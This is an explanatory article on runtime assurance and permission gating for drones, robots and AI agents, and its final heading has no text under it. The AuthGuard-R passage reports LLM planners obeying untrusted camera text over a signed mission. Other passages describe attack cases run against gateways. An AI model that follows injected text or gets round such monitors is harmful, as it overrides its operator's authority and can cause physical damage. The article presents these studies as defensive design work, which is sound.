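# Runtime assurance and safe hold in autonomous vehicles: how the checks work, what happens when one fails, and what is guaranteed

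## What runtime assurance is

Runtime assurance is a design for automated vehicles and machines in which a simple, well-verified part watches a complex part during operation and overrides it when stated conditions fail. The complex part, called the primary controller, drives or flies the vehicle in normal operation and may be a neural network, a large planning program or a human pilot. The simple part consists mainly of a monitor, which checks the conditions to determine whether the primary controller may act, and a fallback controller, which takes over when it may not. The idea has many other names, including safety filtering, sandboxing, active safety and emergency braking (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*).

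F-16 fighters have carried one such system since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) projects the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now, compares that path with a terrain map, and takes control when the path is about to meet the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers needed to know the terrain and how the aircraft responds to one fixed manoeuvre, but did not need to predict what a pilot might do.

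### Why verification before use falls short

Safety engineers prefer to establish that a vehicle is safe before it moves. Commercial aviation's benchmark for the most serious failures is one per billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would need about 114,000 years in the air to log that many hours. Flight testing alone cannot show that an aircraft meets this benchmark, so engineers also rely on analysis, disciplined development and, where they can, mathematical proof that covers every state the system could reach.

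Exhaustively verifying an autonomous vehicle's software is impractical because it has too many possible inputs. A one-megapixel camera image in 256 shades of grey can take 256 to the power of one million values, and a driving or flying program reacts to a long sequence of such images. De Niz, Andersson and Moreno, in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, report that exhaustive techniques do not scale to real systems, and that nobody can determine at design time how machine-learning components will behave at runtime. A proof also needs a formal statement of the correct output, and no one has a formula that separates all images containing a pedestrian from all images without one. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, report that scale and specification are still severe problems when engineers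 try to verify larger models directly.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety in Deep-Learning-Powered Autonomous Systems* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes two further problems with learned controllers. Neural networks make errors on objects unlike those in their training data. They also usually run on general-purpose operating systems and graphics processors built for good average speed, where response times vary a great deal, so a correct steering command may arrive too late.

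### The Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance usually follows the Simplex architecture, which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, at first to let engineers upgrade running systems safely. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories that kept outdated software because a faulty update could halt production. The standard protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and take the majority's output, but this doesn't allow safe upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the majority outvotes them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

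Simplex allows two controllers to produce different outputs as long as both satisfy the safety requirements, so a new controller designed for higher performance can run beside an older, dependable one. The developers demonstrated this with a personal computer that balanced an inverted pendulum, and they invited the audience to insert arbitrary bugs into the control software while it ran. They reported that performance could improve but not degrade. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the scheme to a semiconductor manufacturing process in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*. Lui Sha published the general principle in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

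Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program they cannot verify and a slow one they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or alter any. A short check then tests whether the result is in order, and a timer limits the wait. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead. The combination always sorts correctly, whatever the fast program contains, and Sha notes that this holds even if a human does the sorting.

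Vehicles are harder to check, because there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. In Sha's solution, the monitor instead predicts the state that would follow from the command, and accepts the command if the fallback controller could still stabilise the vehicle from that state. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example in service. Its normal flight control software is new and elaborate, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 with over 25 years of use. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region that the secondary controller can stabilise.

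This works only if faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, the simple part always runs on time, and it functions correctly under every fault the designers have assumed. A full safety proof has to establish all three. Nesti and colleagues aim for the first two conditions by putting the neural network and the safety functions in separate compartments of one computer, where a small supervising program controls what each compartment may use.

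### One control cycle

Consider a delivery drone with four rotors that must stay inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on the map. Its computer repeats the same cycle many times a second. It reads the state of the vehicle, such as position and velocity. The primary controller proposes a movement. The monitor evaluates its checks on the state and the proposal. If the checks pass, the command goes to the motors unchanged; otherwise a safe command, for instance to hover, takes its place. De Niz and colleagues write this as a rule. For each state *s* the designer fixes a set μ(*s*) of safe commands, and for a proposed command α the output is

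α, if α belongs to μ(*s*); otherwise any member of μ(*s*).

The recoverable set consists of the states from which the fallback controller can still keep the vehicle within its limits. The set has to allow for momentum, since a drone keeps drifting after the order to turn back. The monitor therefore intervenes when the drone's distance from the fence shrinks to the drift plus the distance it can cover in one cycle. If a drone could drift 12 metres and cover 1 metre per cycle, the monitor would have to act 13 metres from the fence.

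Under a further rule, a small piece of verified code sends the hover command if no other command has arrived just before the deadline. De Niz and colleagues tried both rules on a small indoor drone flown by a person with a game controller, whose inputs stood in for an unpredictable algorithm. Unexpectedly, the delays came from the solver that evaluated the geofence rule, which sometimes ran too long. When it did, the timing rule kept the drone inside the fence. The safety mechanism therefore needed a deadline as much as the controller it monitored. The trial shows the mechanism working, but one drone in a laboratory is too little evidence to estimate how often it fails.

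ASTM International, a standards body, has turned the arrangement into a template for drones and, potentially, other aircraft. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), with the designation F3269-21, divides the system into these parts:

| Name in F3269-21 | Task | Assured? |
|---|---|---|
| Complex Function | Acts as the primary controller | No |
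| Input Manager | Validates incoming data, checks them for consistency and passes on assured data | Yes |
| Safety Monitor | Watches for misbehaviour and selects who controls the vehicle | Yes |
| RTA Switch | Passes on the one output that the monitor has selected | Yes |
| Recovery Function (one or more) | Acts as the fallback controller | Yes |

"Assured" means that there is sufficient evidence of an acceptable level of rigour. The Complex Function is part of the system but is not one of its runtime assurance components. A human may act as the Complex Function or as a Recovery Function. The standard distinguishes between a predefined bound and a trigger threshold inside it. Crossing the bound counts as a failure of the whole runtime assurance system, so the monitor uses the threshold, which designers derive from the bound. The system protects only against situations that both the monitor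 and a Recovery Function cover.

### Switching and correcting

Simplex intervenes by switching from the primary controller to the fallback. The alternative is to correct the primary controller's command slightly. Hobbs and colleagues describe a family of methods that do this, called active set invariance filters, which choose the safe command closest to the one proposed. The filter picks the *u* that minimises ‖*u* − *u*<sub>des</sub>‖, where *u*<sub>des</sub> is the primary controller's proposed command and *u* must keep the vehicle within its safe set. If the delivery drone approaches its fence at a shallow angle, a switching monitor would make it hover, while a correcting filter could remove the outward part of its motion and let it continue along the fence.

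Correcting commands gives smoother behaviour and disturbs the mission less, but it requires a mathematical description of how each command changes the distance to danger, and usually more computing power. Switching controllers is easier to analyse, but near the boundary the system can switch back and forth repeatedly, which wears out actuators and unsettles passengers. Designers can reduce this by blending the two commands, or by requiring a wider margin to return control than to remove it.

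Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two policies for returning control to the primary controller. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the violation ends. A latched system keeps the fallback controller in charge until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time passing, the vehicle reaching a particular state, or a human operator consenting. Auto GCAS latches briefly, until the aircraft is on a path clear of the ground.

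### Permission to begin and permission to continue

A monitor may have to decide whether an action can start and, later, whether it can continue. The delivery drone on its launch pad is already in a stable state, so refusing takeoff only delays the parcel. Once the drone is in the air, withdrawing permission means it must start another manoeuvre, which needs battery charge, some knowledge of position and a place to go. Before permitting takeoff, the monitor should therefore consider the whole flight and the fallbacks available along it. Permission to continue covers only a short interval, and the monitor renews it every cycle.

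In the early Simplex work, Sha and colleagues run a new controller on live data and monitor its output, but connect it to the plant only once the output settles. Intervening can also be dangerous at certain times, so the requirements for Auto GCAS forbid an automatic recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, even if the same manoeuvre would be sound elsewhere.

### Five checks and a choice of fallback

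A check is one condition with a pass, fail or unknown result. Five checks apply before and during the delivery drone's flight over a town. The authority check confirms that the flight order came from someone entitled to give it. The software check uses attestation, in which the drone produces a signed report of the software it has loaded and a separate verifier judges that report. The third check is on evidence age, the time between making a measurement or report and using it in a decision. For the navigation check, the monitor compares the protection level with the alert limit. The protection level is a computed bound that the true position error has only a small, stated probability of exceeding, and the alert limit is the largest error the operation can tolerate. The last check is whether the drone and its proposed movement are within the safety envelope, the set of states and actions the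 designer has declared acceptable, and whether the drone is still recoverable.

Most of the Simplex literature concerns this last check, which is reliable only if its inputs are. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed inertial navigation unit, which must not cause Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The other four checks protect the orders, the software and the data that the envelope check depends on.

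A conjunctive gate permits the flight only if every required check passes. It makes a false refusal when it blocks a safe action and a false permit when it allows an unsafe one. False refusals can also reduce safety, by leading pilots to switch the system off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot indicated that a single needless pull-up would probably be enough to cause this.

Once permission lapses, the vehicle enters a fallback mode. A drone can hold (hover in place), return to its launch site, or land at once. In the worst case, it can end the flight by cutting its motors over empty ground, which sacrifices the drone to protect people. A road vehicle can stop. A vehicle is in safe hold when it waits in a stable state that takes little to maintain.

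Which fallback state is safe depends on the vehicle's physics. A car can brake to a standstill and needs no further control to stay there, though stopping in a motorway lane is hazardous. Road-vehicle engineers call the stable, stopped state after a fallback a minimal risk condition. A drone with rotors can hover until its battery runs low. A fixed-wing aircraft loses lift if it stops, so its nearest equivalent is to circle in clear air while its fuel lasts. For spacecraft, Hobbs and colleagues use orbits. One spacecraft can circle another on an elliptical path without firing its thrusters, and if the ellipse is large enough, the two never come too close. A spacecraft must also keep its solar panels in sunlight and its antenna pointed at Earth, so its safe mode has to control power and pointing. A small disturbance can push a vehicle off a loiter circle or a safe orbit, and the fallback controller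 should bring it back.

### When runtime assurance is unsuitable

Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller could do the job, where ordinary simulation and testing give enough confidence, or where engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively. A monitor may also be unnecessary if the system is not critical to safety or the mission. It adds cost, components that can fail and more places to attack, and it can increase the evidence needed for certification. Runtime assurance is more justified when the function is critical, only a complex or learned controller can perform it, and conventional methods cannot certify that controller. Even then, they think engineers still need some prior confidence in the primary controller.

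Physical damage is a separate problem because engineers verify a fallback controller against a model of the intact vehicle, and a drone with a broken rotor no longer matches that model. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha write that the original Simplex design may not function correctly after such a failure, and they propose a modified architecture to handle software and physical failures together.

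## How several checks become one permission

The delivery drone's five checks each produce a separate result, and the monitor has to turn those results into one decision. A conjunctive gate does this with a logical AND:

Permit = C₁ AND C₂ AND … AND Cₙ

Each C is true only if that check has returned a pass. A check's result is unknown if, for example, a sensor goes silent, a report fails to arrive, or the program evaluating the check crashes. The gate treats an unknown result as a fail, because otherwise a drone grounded because of one sensor's reading could regain permission to fly when that sensor went silent.

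*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) defines a gate of this kind for AI agents in high-risk work, such as preparing medication orders. The gate permits an action only if the agent's planner has proposed it and every mandatory check has returned a pass, so the checks can veto an action but never start one. A designer may leave out a check that does not apply, but the policy must record the reason. The policy for a drone without a parachute, for instance, would explain why it has no parachute check.

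Designers also have to decide how long a silence can last before it counts as a failure. In F Prime, a flight software framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a health monitor regularly sends each component a message and waits for the reply. According to F Prime's *Health Monitoring Functionality*, a component causes a warning if it misses one time limit and a fatal event if it stays silent past a longer one. An optional hardware timer resets the processor if the health monitor itself hangs.

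### Vetoes and scores

The main alternative to requiring every check to pass is a weighted score. Suppose the delivery drone's monitor rates each check from 0 to 100 and permits the flight if the average is at least 75. Authority scores 98, software 97, evidence age 99, navigation 5 and safety envelope 96. The average is 79, so the drone takes off without a reliable position estimate. The safety envelope score is also meaningless, because the monitor calculated it from the bad position.

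Zabolotnii found this pattern in a software vendor's introductory documentation. The vendor's example adds three weighted probabilities and quarantines a message if the total reaches 0.6. A message with an 85% probability of being a request for credentials scores 0.38 from that probability alone, so it is not quarantined.

To compare the two rules, Zabolotnii built 174 test cases, half containing a fault and half harmless, for a coding agent that proposes changes to files. Of the 63 faults that should have been blocked outright, the score with the vendor's weights and threshold admitted 56, while the conjunction admitted none. The conjunction also refused two or three of the 87 harmless cases, depending on the version of the checks, while the vendor's score refused none. Because Zabolotnii wrote both the gate and the cases, the conjunction's success in blocking all 63 faults is weak evidence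 about faults that other people might introduce.

The score did much better after tuning. With the best weights and threshold, chosen in hindsight, it made the same decision as the conjunction in every case. Zabolotnii proves when this happens for warning signals that are either on or off, provided that all weights are positive and each signal sometimes fires alone. The two rules agree exactly when the refusal threshold is no higher than the smallest weight:

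0 < τ ≤ min wᵢ

If no signal fires, the score is zero and both rules permit the action. If at least one fires, the score is at least the smallest weight, so a threshold at or below that weight guarantees a refusal. If the threshold is above some signal's weight, the score rule permits the action when only that signal fires, while the conjunction refuses it. The two rules therefore match only when the designer has set the score so that any one signal is enough to refuse.

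Scores are still useful for hazards that build up from several small problems. Moderate wind, a slightly weak battery and some vibration may each be within limits but dangerous together, and three separate checks would pass them. A designer can address this by calculating a combined risk score and adding a limit on it as one more check that must pass. Zabolotnii likewise allows scores to guide monitoring and to reduce an agent's freedom, but never to waive a failed check.

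### The price of each added check

Nothing can outvote a veto, including when the veto is wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines with learned control, puts both sides of the problem: a high average success rate can hide rare but severe failures, while indiscriminate refusal prevents useful work. If each of *n* checks fails wrongly with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the chance that the gate refuses a safe request is

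1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

As an illustration, if each check wrongly fails 1% of the time, the gate rejects 4.9% of safe requests with five checks and 9.6% with ten.

Before takeoff, a false refusal may only require a second attempt. In flight, the monitor repeats its checks many times a second, so even tiny error rates add up. Five checks evaluated ten times a second make 180,000 evaluations an hour. If each evaluation has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly failing, the chance of at least one false refusal in an hour is about 16%.

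As with Auto GCAS, false refusals can lead people to switch the protection off. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, lets users disable some of the checks that must pass before the motors can start. ArduPilot's *Pre-Arm Safety Checks* warns users never to do this except in bench tests, because they could lose the vehicle.

### Waiting for several failures in a row

A designer can reduce false refusals by requiring the same check to fail several times in a row before the monitor refuses permission. Suppose each of the five checks fails wrongly in 1% of evaluations, 10,000 times as often as before. The monitor would then record about 1,800 wrong failures an hour, far too many to fly with. If evaluations are independent, the chance that three in a row all fail wrongly is 0.01³, or one in a million. Requiring three failures in a row therefore brings the hourly chance of a false refusal back to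 about 16%.

Requiring three failures in a row delays the response. At ten evaluations a second, waiting for the second and third failures takes 0.2 seconds. The drone in the previous section's geofence example covered 1 metre per cycle and needed the monitor to act 13 metres from the fence. With a run of three, the first failure would have to occur at 15 metres. The delay is longer if the check misses the hazard in any of the first three evaluations. If it detects a real hazard in 90% of evaluations, the chance that it does so in all three is only 73%.

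This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, but errors in successive evaluations are often related. For example, low sun can blind a camera for several seconds. If a false failure has a 90% chance of persisting to the next evaluation, 81% of false failures last for at least three evaluations, so requiring three in a row removes only about a fifth of them. The problem is worse when a monitor evaluates a sensor ten times a second but the sensor updates only once a second, because three failures in a row may come from one bad measurement.

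Separate checks can also share errors. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that redundant components may depend on the same software, communication, calibration or power supply. When one fault disables several supposedly separate parts, engineers call it a common-cause failure. If all five checks wrongly fail on the same occasions, the false refusal rate is 1% instead of 4.9%. But shared errors are dangerous when the checks wrongly pass. Two checks that each miss a hazard 1% of the time will both miss it once in 10,000 cases if their errors are independent, but once in 100 if they always err together.

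### Hazards that only one check can see

Five checks do not give the drone five chances to catch every hazard. If check *i* detects a particular hazard with probability *dᵢ*, and the errors are independent, the gate misses it with probability

(1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂) … (1 − *dₙ*)

Suppose someone has altered the drone's software in a way that only the attestation check can detect. If that check detects 95% of such changes, the gate misses 5% of them, as it would without the other four checks. If no check covers a hazard, every check's probability of missing it is 1, so the hazard always passes the gate.

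Zabolotnii's results show how large this gap can be. For a second test, an AI model from OpenAI wrote 124 new cases from a description of the policy, without seeing the gate or the earlier cases. The conjunction and the tuned score admitted the same 35 of the 79 faults. Some of these were outside what the detectors were meant to catch, and two were errors in the test setup. Of the 62 faults the detectors were meant to catch, 16 got through, about a quarter. No way of combining the results could have caught them, because no detector had responded.

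*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that is ordered to move to a pallet. Its out-of-date map shows a clear aisle. A check on the instruction passes because the instruction is harmless, and the motor controller accepts the proposed speed on the assumption that the map is correct. Nothing tests whether the map is reliable, so the robot drives into an aisle that may be blocked, and no component reports a fault.

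Or's proposed gate has seven parts, which cover the meaning of the command, the reliability of the estimated state, physical feasibility, timing, operating rules, the available fallback and the quality of the record. This list differs from the delivery drone's five checks, but requiring every check to pass works equally well with either. Designers have to find the right checks by analysing the hazards of the particular vehicle.

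### A gate for landing one drone on another

Sahu and Kumar (2026), in *RTK-Vision PPO for Autonomous Micro UAV Recovery on an Airborne Carrier*, built a small, complete gate for an unusual manoeuvre. A 1.9-kilogram drone takes off from a 14-kilogram carrier drone in mid-air, flies its own mission, and lands back on the carrier's deck, which is 0.95 metres across. Both aircraft use satellite positioning with corrections that reduce errors to a few centimetres, and the small drone has a camera that looks for a marker on the deck. A learned policy steers the final approach. A fixed set of rules, separate from the policy, decides whether the drone may descend:

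| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Horizontal distance from the landing point | below 0.20 m |
| Time since the last accepted view of the marker | below 0.60 s |
| Carrier's tilt in roll and in pitch | each below 8° |
| Speed relative to the carrier | vertical below 0.35 m/s, horizontal below 0.30 m/s |

The gate evaluates all four conditions 20 times a second. They must hold continuously for at least 0.3 seconds (the dwell time), or about six evaluations, before the drone may descend. If any condition fails during the descent, the drone hovers until all four hold again. After touchdown, the small drone and the carrier separately confirm the docking. The carrier starts its own descent only when both confirmations have held for at least half a second.

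This gate takes longer to grant permission than to refuse it, and it refuses without waiting for several failures in a row. That suits the manoeuvre, because a needless pause does little harm while the drone has battery left, but a bad touchdown could damage both aircraft.

The small drone completed the full mission in 13 of 14 outdoor trials. In the remaining trial, the light made the marker hard to see for a long time and the drone arrived over the deck moving sideways too fast. The gate paused the descent, and the team ended the trial before contact. Sahu and Kumar also examined the 0.45% of 2,000 simulated landings that failed. They identified three causes:

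- The camera found the marker late, so the drone arrived too fast and ran out of time while the gate held it back.
- The carrier's tilt swung between 6 and 9 degrees two to five times a second, and the descent kept pausing and resuming.
- The position estimate drifted by more than 5 centimetres. The drone stalled at the edge of the permitted zone because the policy's own estimate showed no remaining error to correct.

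In all of these cases, the gate kept the drone from landing but prevented unsafe contact. The tilt case also shows the danger of waiting for repeated failures. At those frequencies, each swing past 8 degrees would last less than 0.25 seconds, so a rule that required 0.3 seconds of continuous failure would never have triggered.

Fourteen trials are too few to establish a low accident rate. A gate that allowed unsafe contact in a fifth of landings would still have about a 4% chance of completing 14 landings without any. The gate is independent of the policy's decisions, but both rely on the same positioning equipment and camera, so an error in those sensors can affect both.

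The limits also interact. A drone moving at 0.30 metres per second can travel 0.18 metres in the 0.60 seconds allowed since it last detected the marker, which is nearly the whole horizontal allowance. Satellite positioning keeps updating and should register most of that movement, but a designer who sets each limit separately may still permit a combination that nobody has examined.

### PX4's arming checks

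Both aircraft in Sahu and Kumar's trials use PX4, an open-source autopilot. Arming a drone means supplying power to its motors. PX4's *Arm, Disarm, Prearm Configuration* lists conditions that prevent arming, including an uncalibrated or faulty sensor, an engaged safety setting, and a fault in the remote ID unit, which broadcasts the drone's identity. The autopilot runs these checks ten times a second, before and after arming.

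Some requirements depend on the flight mode. A mode steered by a person needs a working hand controller, and one that brings the drone home needs a recorded home position. According to PX4's *Flight Modes (Developers)*, if a mode's requirement is not met, a drone on the ground cannot arm in that mode, an armed drone cannot switch into it, and a drone already using it starts a fallback, which PX4 calls a failsafe.

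PX4 often treats missing information as a failure. Its *FailsafeFlags (UORB message)* has one flag for a parachute that is "missing or unhealthy", and similar flags for the remote ID unit and the receiver that detects other aircraft. A developer on the PX4 forum reported in *Failsafe_flags* that version 1.15.4 initially sets the "invalid" flags to true. If the developer read the code correctly, a measurement counts as bad until a check finds it good.

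Developers can also add flight modes that run on a second computer aboard the drone. The autopilot regularly polls these modes, even in flight, to check whether they can run, and removes any that don't respond from its list of valid components, as PX4's *ArmingCheckRequest (UORB message)* describes. If a mode crashes or stops responding while it is flying the drone, PX4 triggers a failsafe.

These added modes show how false refusals can increase with the number of components. Their replies pass through a queue of limited length. PX4's *ArmingCheckReply (UORB message)* explains that if the queue is too short, replies from the fifth mode onwards overwrite earlier ones, and the autopilot wrongly reports working modes as unresponsive. The queue had four places in an earlier version of the message and has eight in the current one. Such errors do not fit the independent probabilities used above,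 because they appear when someone installs a fifth mode and can then recur in every round of checks.

PX4 also lets a developer have a mode postpone non-essential failsafes, for example to ignore a low-battery failsafe until a winch has finished its work. That choice reflects a judgement that interrupting the winch is worse than draining the battery further. With a conjunctive gate, the designer makes this kind of judgement when deciding which checks are mandatory.

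### Reason codes and the order of failures

An operator needs to know why the gate refused. Zabolotnii notes that a conjunction of checks can always supply a reason code identifying the check that failed, whereas a summed score does not show which condition caused the refusal. The code does not explain why the detector responded, so the operator may still have to find that out.

Each kind of event in PX4 has a unique name, from which the software calculates a 24-bit number. *Events Interface* explains that the number stays the same as long as the name does, and that ground stations get the matching text from a separate file. Developers give each event a severity, from "emergency" down to "debug", and can set different levels for the pilot and the log. For example, an automatic return home may be a warning to the pilot but routine information in the log, because the system responded as intended.

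A program that stops at the first failed check can refuse permission quickly, but it reports only one reason. The operator fixes that problem, tries again, and discovers the next. PX4 avoids this by keeping a list of all the failed checks and sending it whenever the list changes or a ground station connects. QGroundControl, a ground-station program, collects the failures that apply to the selected flight mode and picks out those rated "warning" or worse. The drone's lights and sounds show whether it is ready to fly, but according to PX4's *QGroundControl Flight-Readiness Status*, only the ground station shows exactly why it isn't.

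A technician repairing a drone needs to see the cause of a failure first, but a list sorted by severity may not put it at the top. For example, a dead satellite receiver may also leave the drone without a valid position or a home location, and the list could put one of these consequences above the receiver fault. A pilot in flight is more concerned with what the drone will do next. When several failsafes trigger together, PX4 takes the most severe of their actions.

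The codes should also distinguish a failed check from one whose result is unknown, although the gate refuses in both cases. PX4's flag for a "missing or unhealthy" parachute is enough for the gate, but the owner can't tell from the flag alone whether to reconnect a cable or replace the parachute.

### The gap between check and use

By the time a vehicle acts on a permission, the measurements behind it are already slightly old. Designers can allow for a short gap in the limits themselves. Or does this for the warehouse robot with a stopping distance:

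*d* = *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*) + margin

Here *v* is the speed, *τ* the delay between sensing and control, and *a* the braking deceleration. At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.95 metres of clear floor. If only 0.8 metres is confirmed clear, the gate should block the movement. Without the delay term, the requirement would be 0.65 metres, and the gate would wrongly permit the movement.

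Longer gaps need a different solution, because the situation may change in ways that no margin can cover. For example, after an operator approves a delivery flight, someone might load a new route or update the software before takeoff. In Zabolotnii's design, an approval applies only to the exact versions that the reviewer saw. It lapses if the rules, the component, the input, the proposed action or its context changes. The gate also repeats every check just before the action.

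Zabolotnii tested this on 18 invented sequences of events, written by hand. The full design gave the intended result in all 18, compared with 12 for a gate that looked only at the current check results and 13 for a version that carried approvals over after changes. In a separate test on 72 proposed actions, also invented, a separately written program that kept the same record of versions and approvals did as well as Zabolotnii's. The improvement seems to come from keeping track of what each approval covered, which other designs can do too.

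Some conditions matter only at one moment. Zabolotnii requires a qualified reviewer to be available when the agent asks for a review, but a completed approval stays valid even if the reviewer then leaves. Other conditions, such as wind, battery charge and position, have to remain acceptable throughout the flight. PX4 also cuts power to the motors by default if a drone has not taken off within ten seconds of being armed.

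## Checking who may command the vehicle

Before the delivery drone obeys an order, the authority check has to establish that the message came from its apparent sender, that the sender has the right to give the order, and that the right still covers this action at this place and time. A dispatcher whose shift ended an hour ago may still have a working radio and key, so a message can be genuine even though its sender no longer has the right to send the drone anywhere.

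### Authenticating the message

Many drones and ground stations communicate through MAVLink, an open message protocol. Its second version lets a sender sign each message. According to MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, sender and receiver hold the same 32-byte secret key, and the sender appends 13 bytes to the message: one for the number of the radio link, six for a timestamp and six for the signature. The signature comes from SHA-256, a standard function that turns any data into a short fingerprint:

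signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + header + payload + checksum + link number + timestamp)

The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and discards the message if the results differ. A sender without the key has about one chance in 281 trillion of guessing a signature.

The timestamp protects against someone recording messages and sending them again. It must increase with every message on a link, and the receiver rejects a message that is older than the previous one from the same source or more than a minute behind the receiver's clock. This protection depends on the clock. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* notes that the autopilot saves its timestamp on an orderly shutdown, but most people just pull out the battery, so after a restart the timestamp usually returns to its value from the day someone set the key.

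Signing does not encrypt the message, so others can still read it. PX4 leaves signing off by default, and turning it on has no effect until someone loads a key over a USB cable. Even then, PX4 accepts three kinds of unsigned message: radio status, positions of nearby aircraft and collision warnings. These matter for safety and may come from equipment that cannot sign. *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists the lack of default authentication as a vulnerability with a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and gives signing as the available protection.

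If the dispatcher, a technician and an observer's tablet all share the same key, any of them can produce a valid signature. The drone can then verify that an order came from one of them, but not that the sender is allowed to redirect a delivery.

### Permissions with limits

A permission can be limited to specific actions. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot that must deliver medicine to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. The operator signs the mission with a private key that only the operator holds, so the signature identifies who gave the order. The signed mission specifies the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, numerical limits such as speed, the required state of the robot, and an expiry time. A program separate from the robot's planner checks each proposed action against these fields and blocks it unless all of them match.

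Suppose the robot's camera picks up a notice that Station 101 is closed and packages should go to Station 103. The route to Station 103 may be safe, but the operator has not authorised it. AuthGuard-R labels each piece of information with its source and does not let text from a camera change the destination. If the notice is correct, the operator can sign a new mission.

Chepuri and Srivastava tested the program with two language models as planners in 240 trials where untrusted text contradicted the signed mission. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the text in 23 of 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. The program rejected all 109 resulting actions and, in a separate test, accepted all seven legitimate actions. The results are preliminary and involved no physical robot, but the large difference between the planners supports keeping the permission check outside the planner.

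A permission that expires halfway through a manoeuvre can itself create a hazard. *DynaHarness* (2026), a control framework for robot arms and other robots, gives each action a budget and does not start any action that cannot finish within its budget. The delivery drone's monitor could apply the same rule to time and reject a ten-minute flight when the permission has six minutes left.

### Single use and revocation

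A permission for one delivery should not allow two. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a permission that starts as issued and ends as consumed, expired or revoked, after which it cannot be reactivated. Single use is hardest to enforce when two copies of an order arrive together, because both could be accepted before the permission is marked as consumed. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials with 32 simultaneous attempts each, and exactly one attempt succeeded in every trial. In another 100 trials, they revoked a permission during an attempt to use it, and every trial ended in a valid final state. Their prototype handles money transfers and keeps its permissions in memory, so the trials do not test whether a drone and a ground station can agree on a permission's state over an unreliable radio link.

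Revocation must also cover commands already in the queue. *NavGPT-3* (2026), a navigation system for robots, uses a version number that increases whenever a permission is revoked or replaced. Each command carries the number under which the planner issued it. If the operator withdraws permission 7 and later grants permission 8, a leftover command from permission 7 stays invalid.

### A lease for one excavator movement

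Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, combine these ideas in a design for a 30-tonne excavator, which they tested in simulation. The excavator needs about 11 seconds to swing a full bucket round before it starts dumping, and the operator may close the dump site in that time. The design uses a lease, a permission with an expiry time, that covers one exact movement once:

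1. The operator issues a contract that sets out the permitted sites, skills and limits.
2. A planner, which may be a language model, proposes an action. A trusted program converts it into an exact path for the four joints, and another checks that path against the machine's mechanical and hydraulic limits.
3. A gateway issues the lease. It contains fingerprints of the action, the path, the starting state and the contract, along with an expiry time and the amount of joint drift allowed before the start.
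4. Just before the movement, the gateway checks that the lease is genuine, unexpired and unused, that all the fingerprints match, that the operator's permission still holds, and that the joints have not drifted too far. It blocks changes to the permission during these checks, so a revocation cannot slip in between the check and the start. It then marks the lease as used and releases the path to the controller.
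5. During the movement, a supervisor checks the permission and the joint positions every 10 milliseconds. If the permission has ended, the contract has changed or the joints have strayed too far, the supervisor requests a stop. The excavator needs a new lease to resume.

The allowed drift is about 5.5 to 6.6 degrees, depending on the movement. Some allowance is essential because the joints had moved slightly before all 52 delayed starts in the loaded tests, and a gateway that required an exact match would have refused every one.

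Heydari Shahna and colleagues ran 552 attack cases against the gateway, 504 of which could lead to an unauthorised movement. With no checks, all 504 did. A second version made its full checks only at approval, and at the start checked only whether the lease was authentic, unexpired and unused. It let 120 through. The full design let none through and accepted all 120 harmless cases.

The team also closed the dump site at ten different moments in each of four simulated digging jobs. Without supervision during the movement, the excavator dumped up to 1.23 cubic metres of soil, a full load, on the closed site. With supervision, it dumped nothing if the site closed before dumping began, and at most 0.33 cubic metres if the site closed later. Some of that soil was already in the air when the permission ended.

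How the excavator stops also matters. Freezing the arm's target position limited the spill to 0.24 cubic metres, but doing this during a swing overloaded the arm's drive, and the arm swung back by 25 degrees and took up to 6.3 seconds to settle. The full design instead calculates a smooth path to rest and curls the bucket to keep the soil in. With this path, the arm settled within 2.1 seconds and swung back by 0.05 degrees.

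The guarantee assumes that nobody can forge a lease, that the clock, sensors and path generator are trustworthy, and that only the gateway can send commands to the actuators. It also assumes that the program finds an acceptable stopping path in time. The program found one in every test, but the excavator's base was always stationary, and none of the tests used a real machine.

### From revocation to standstill

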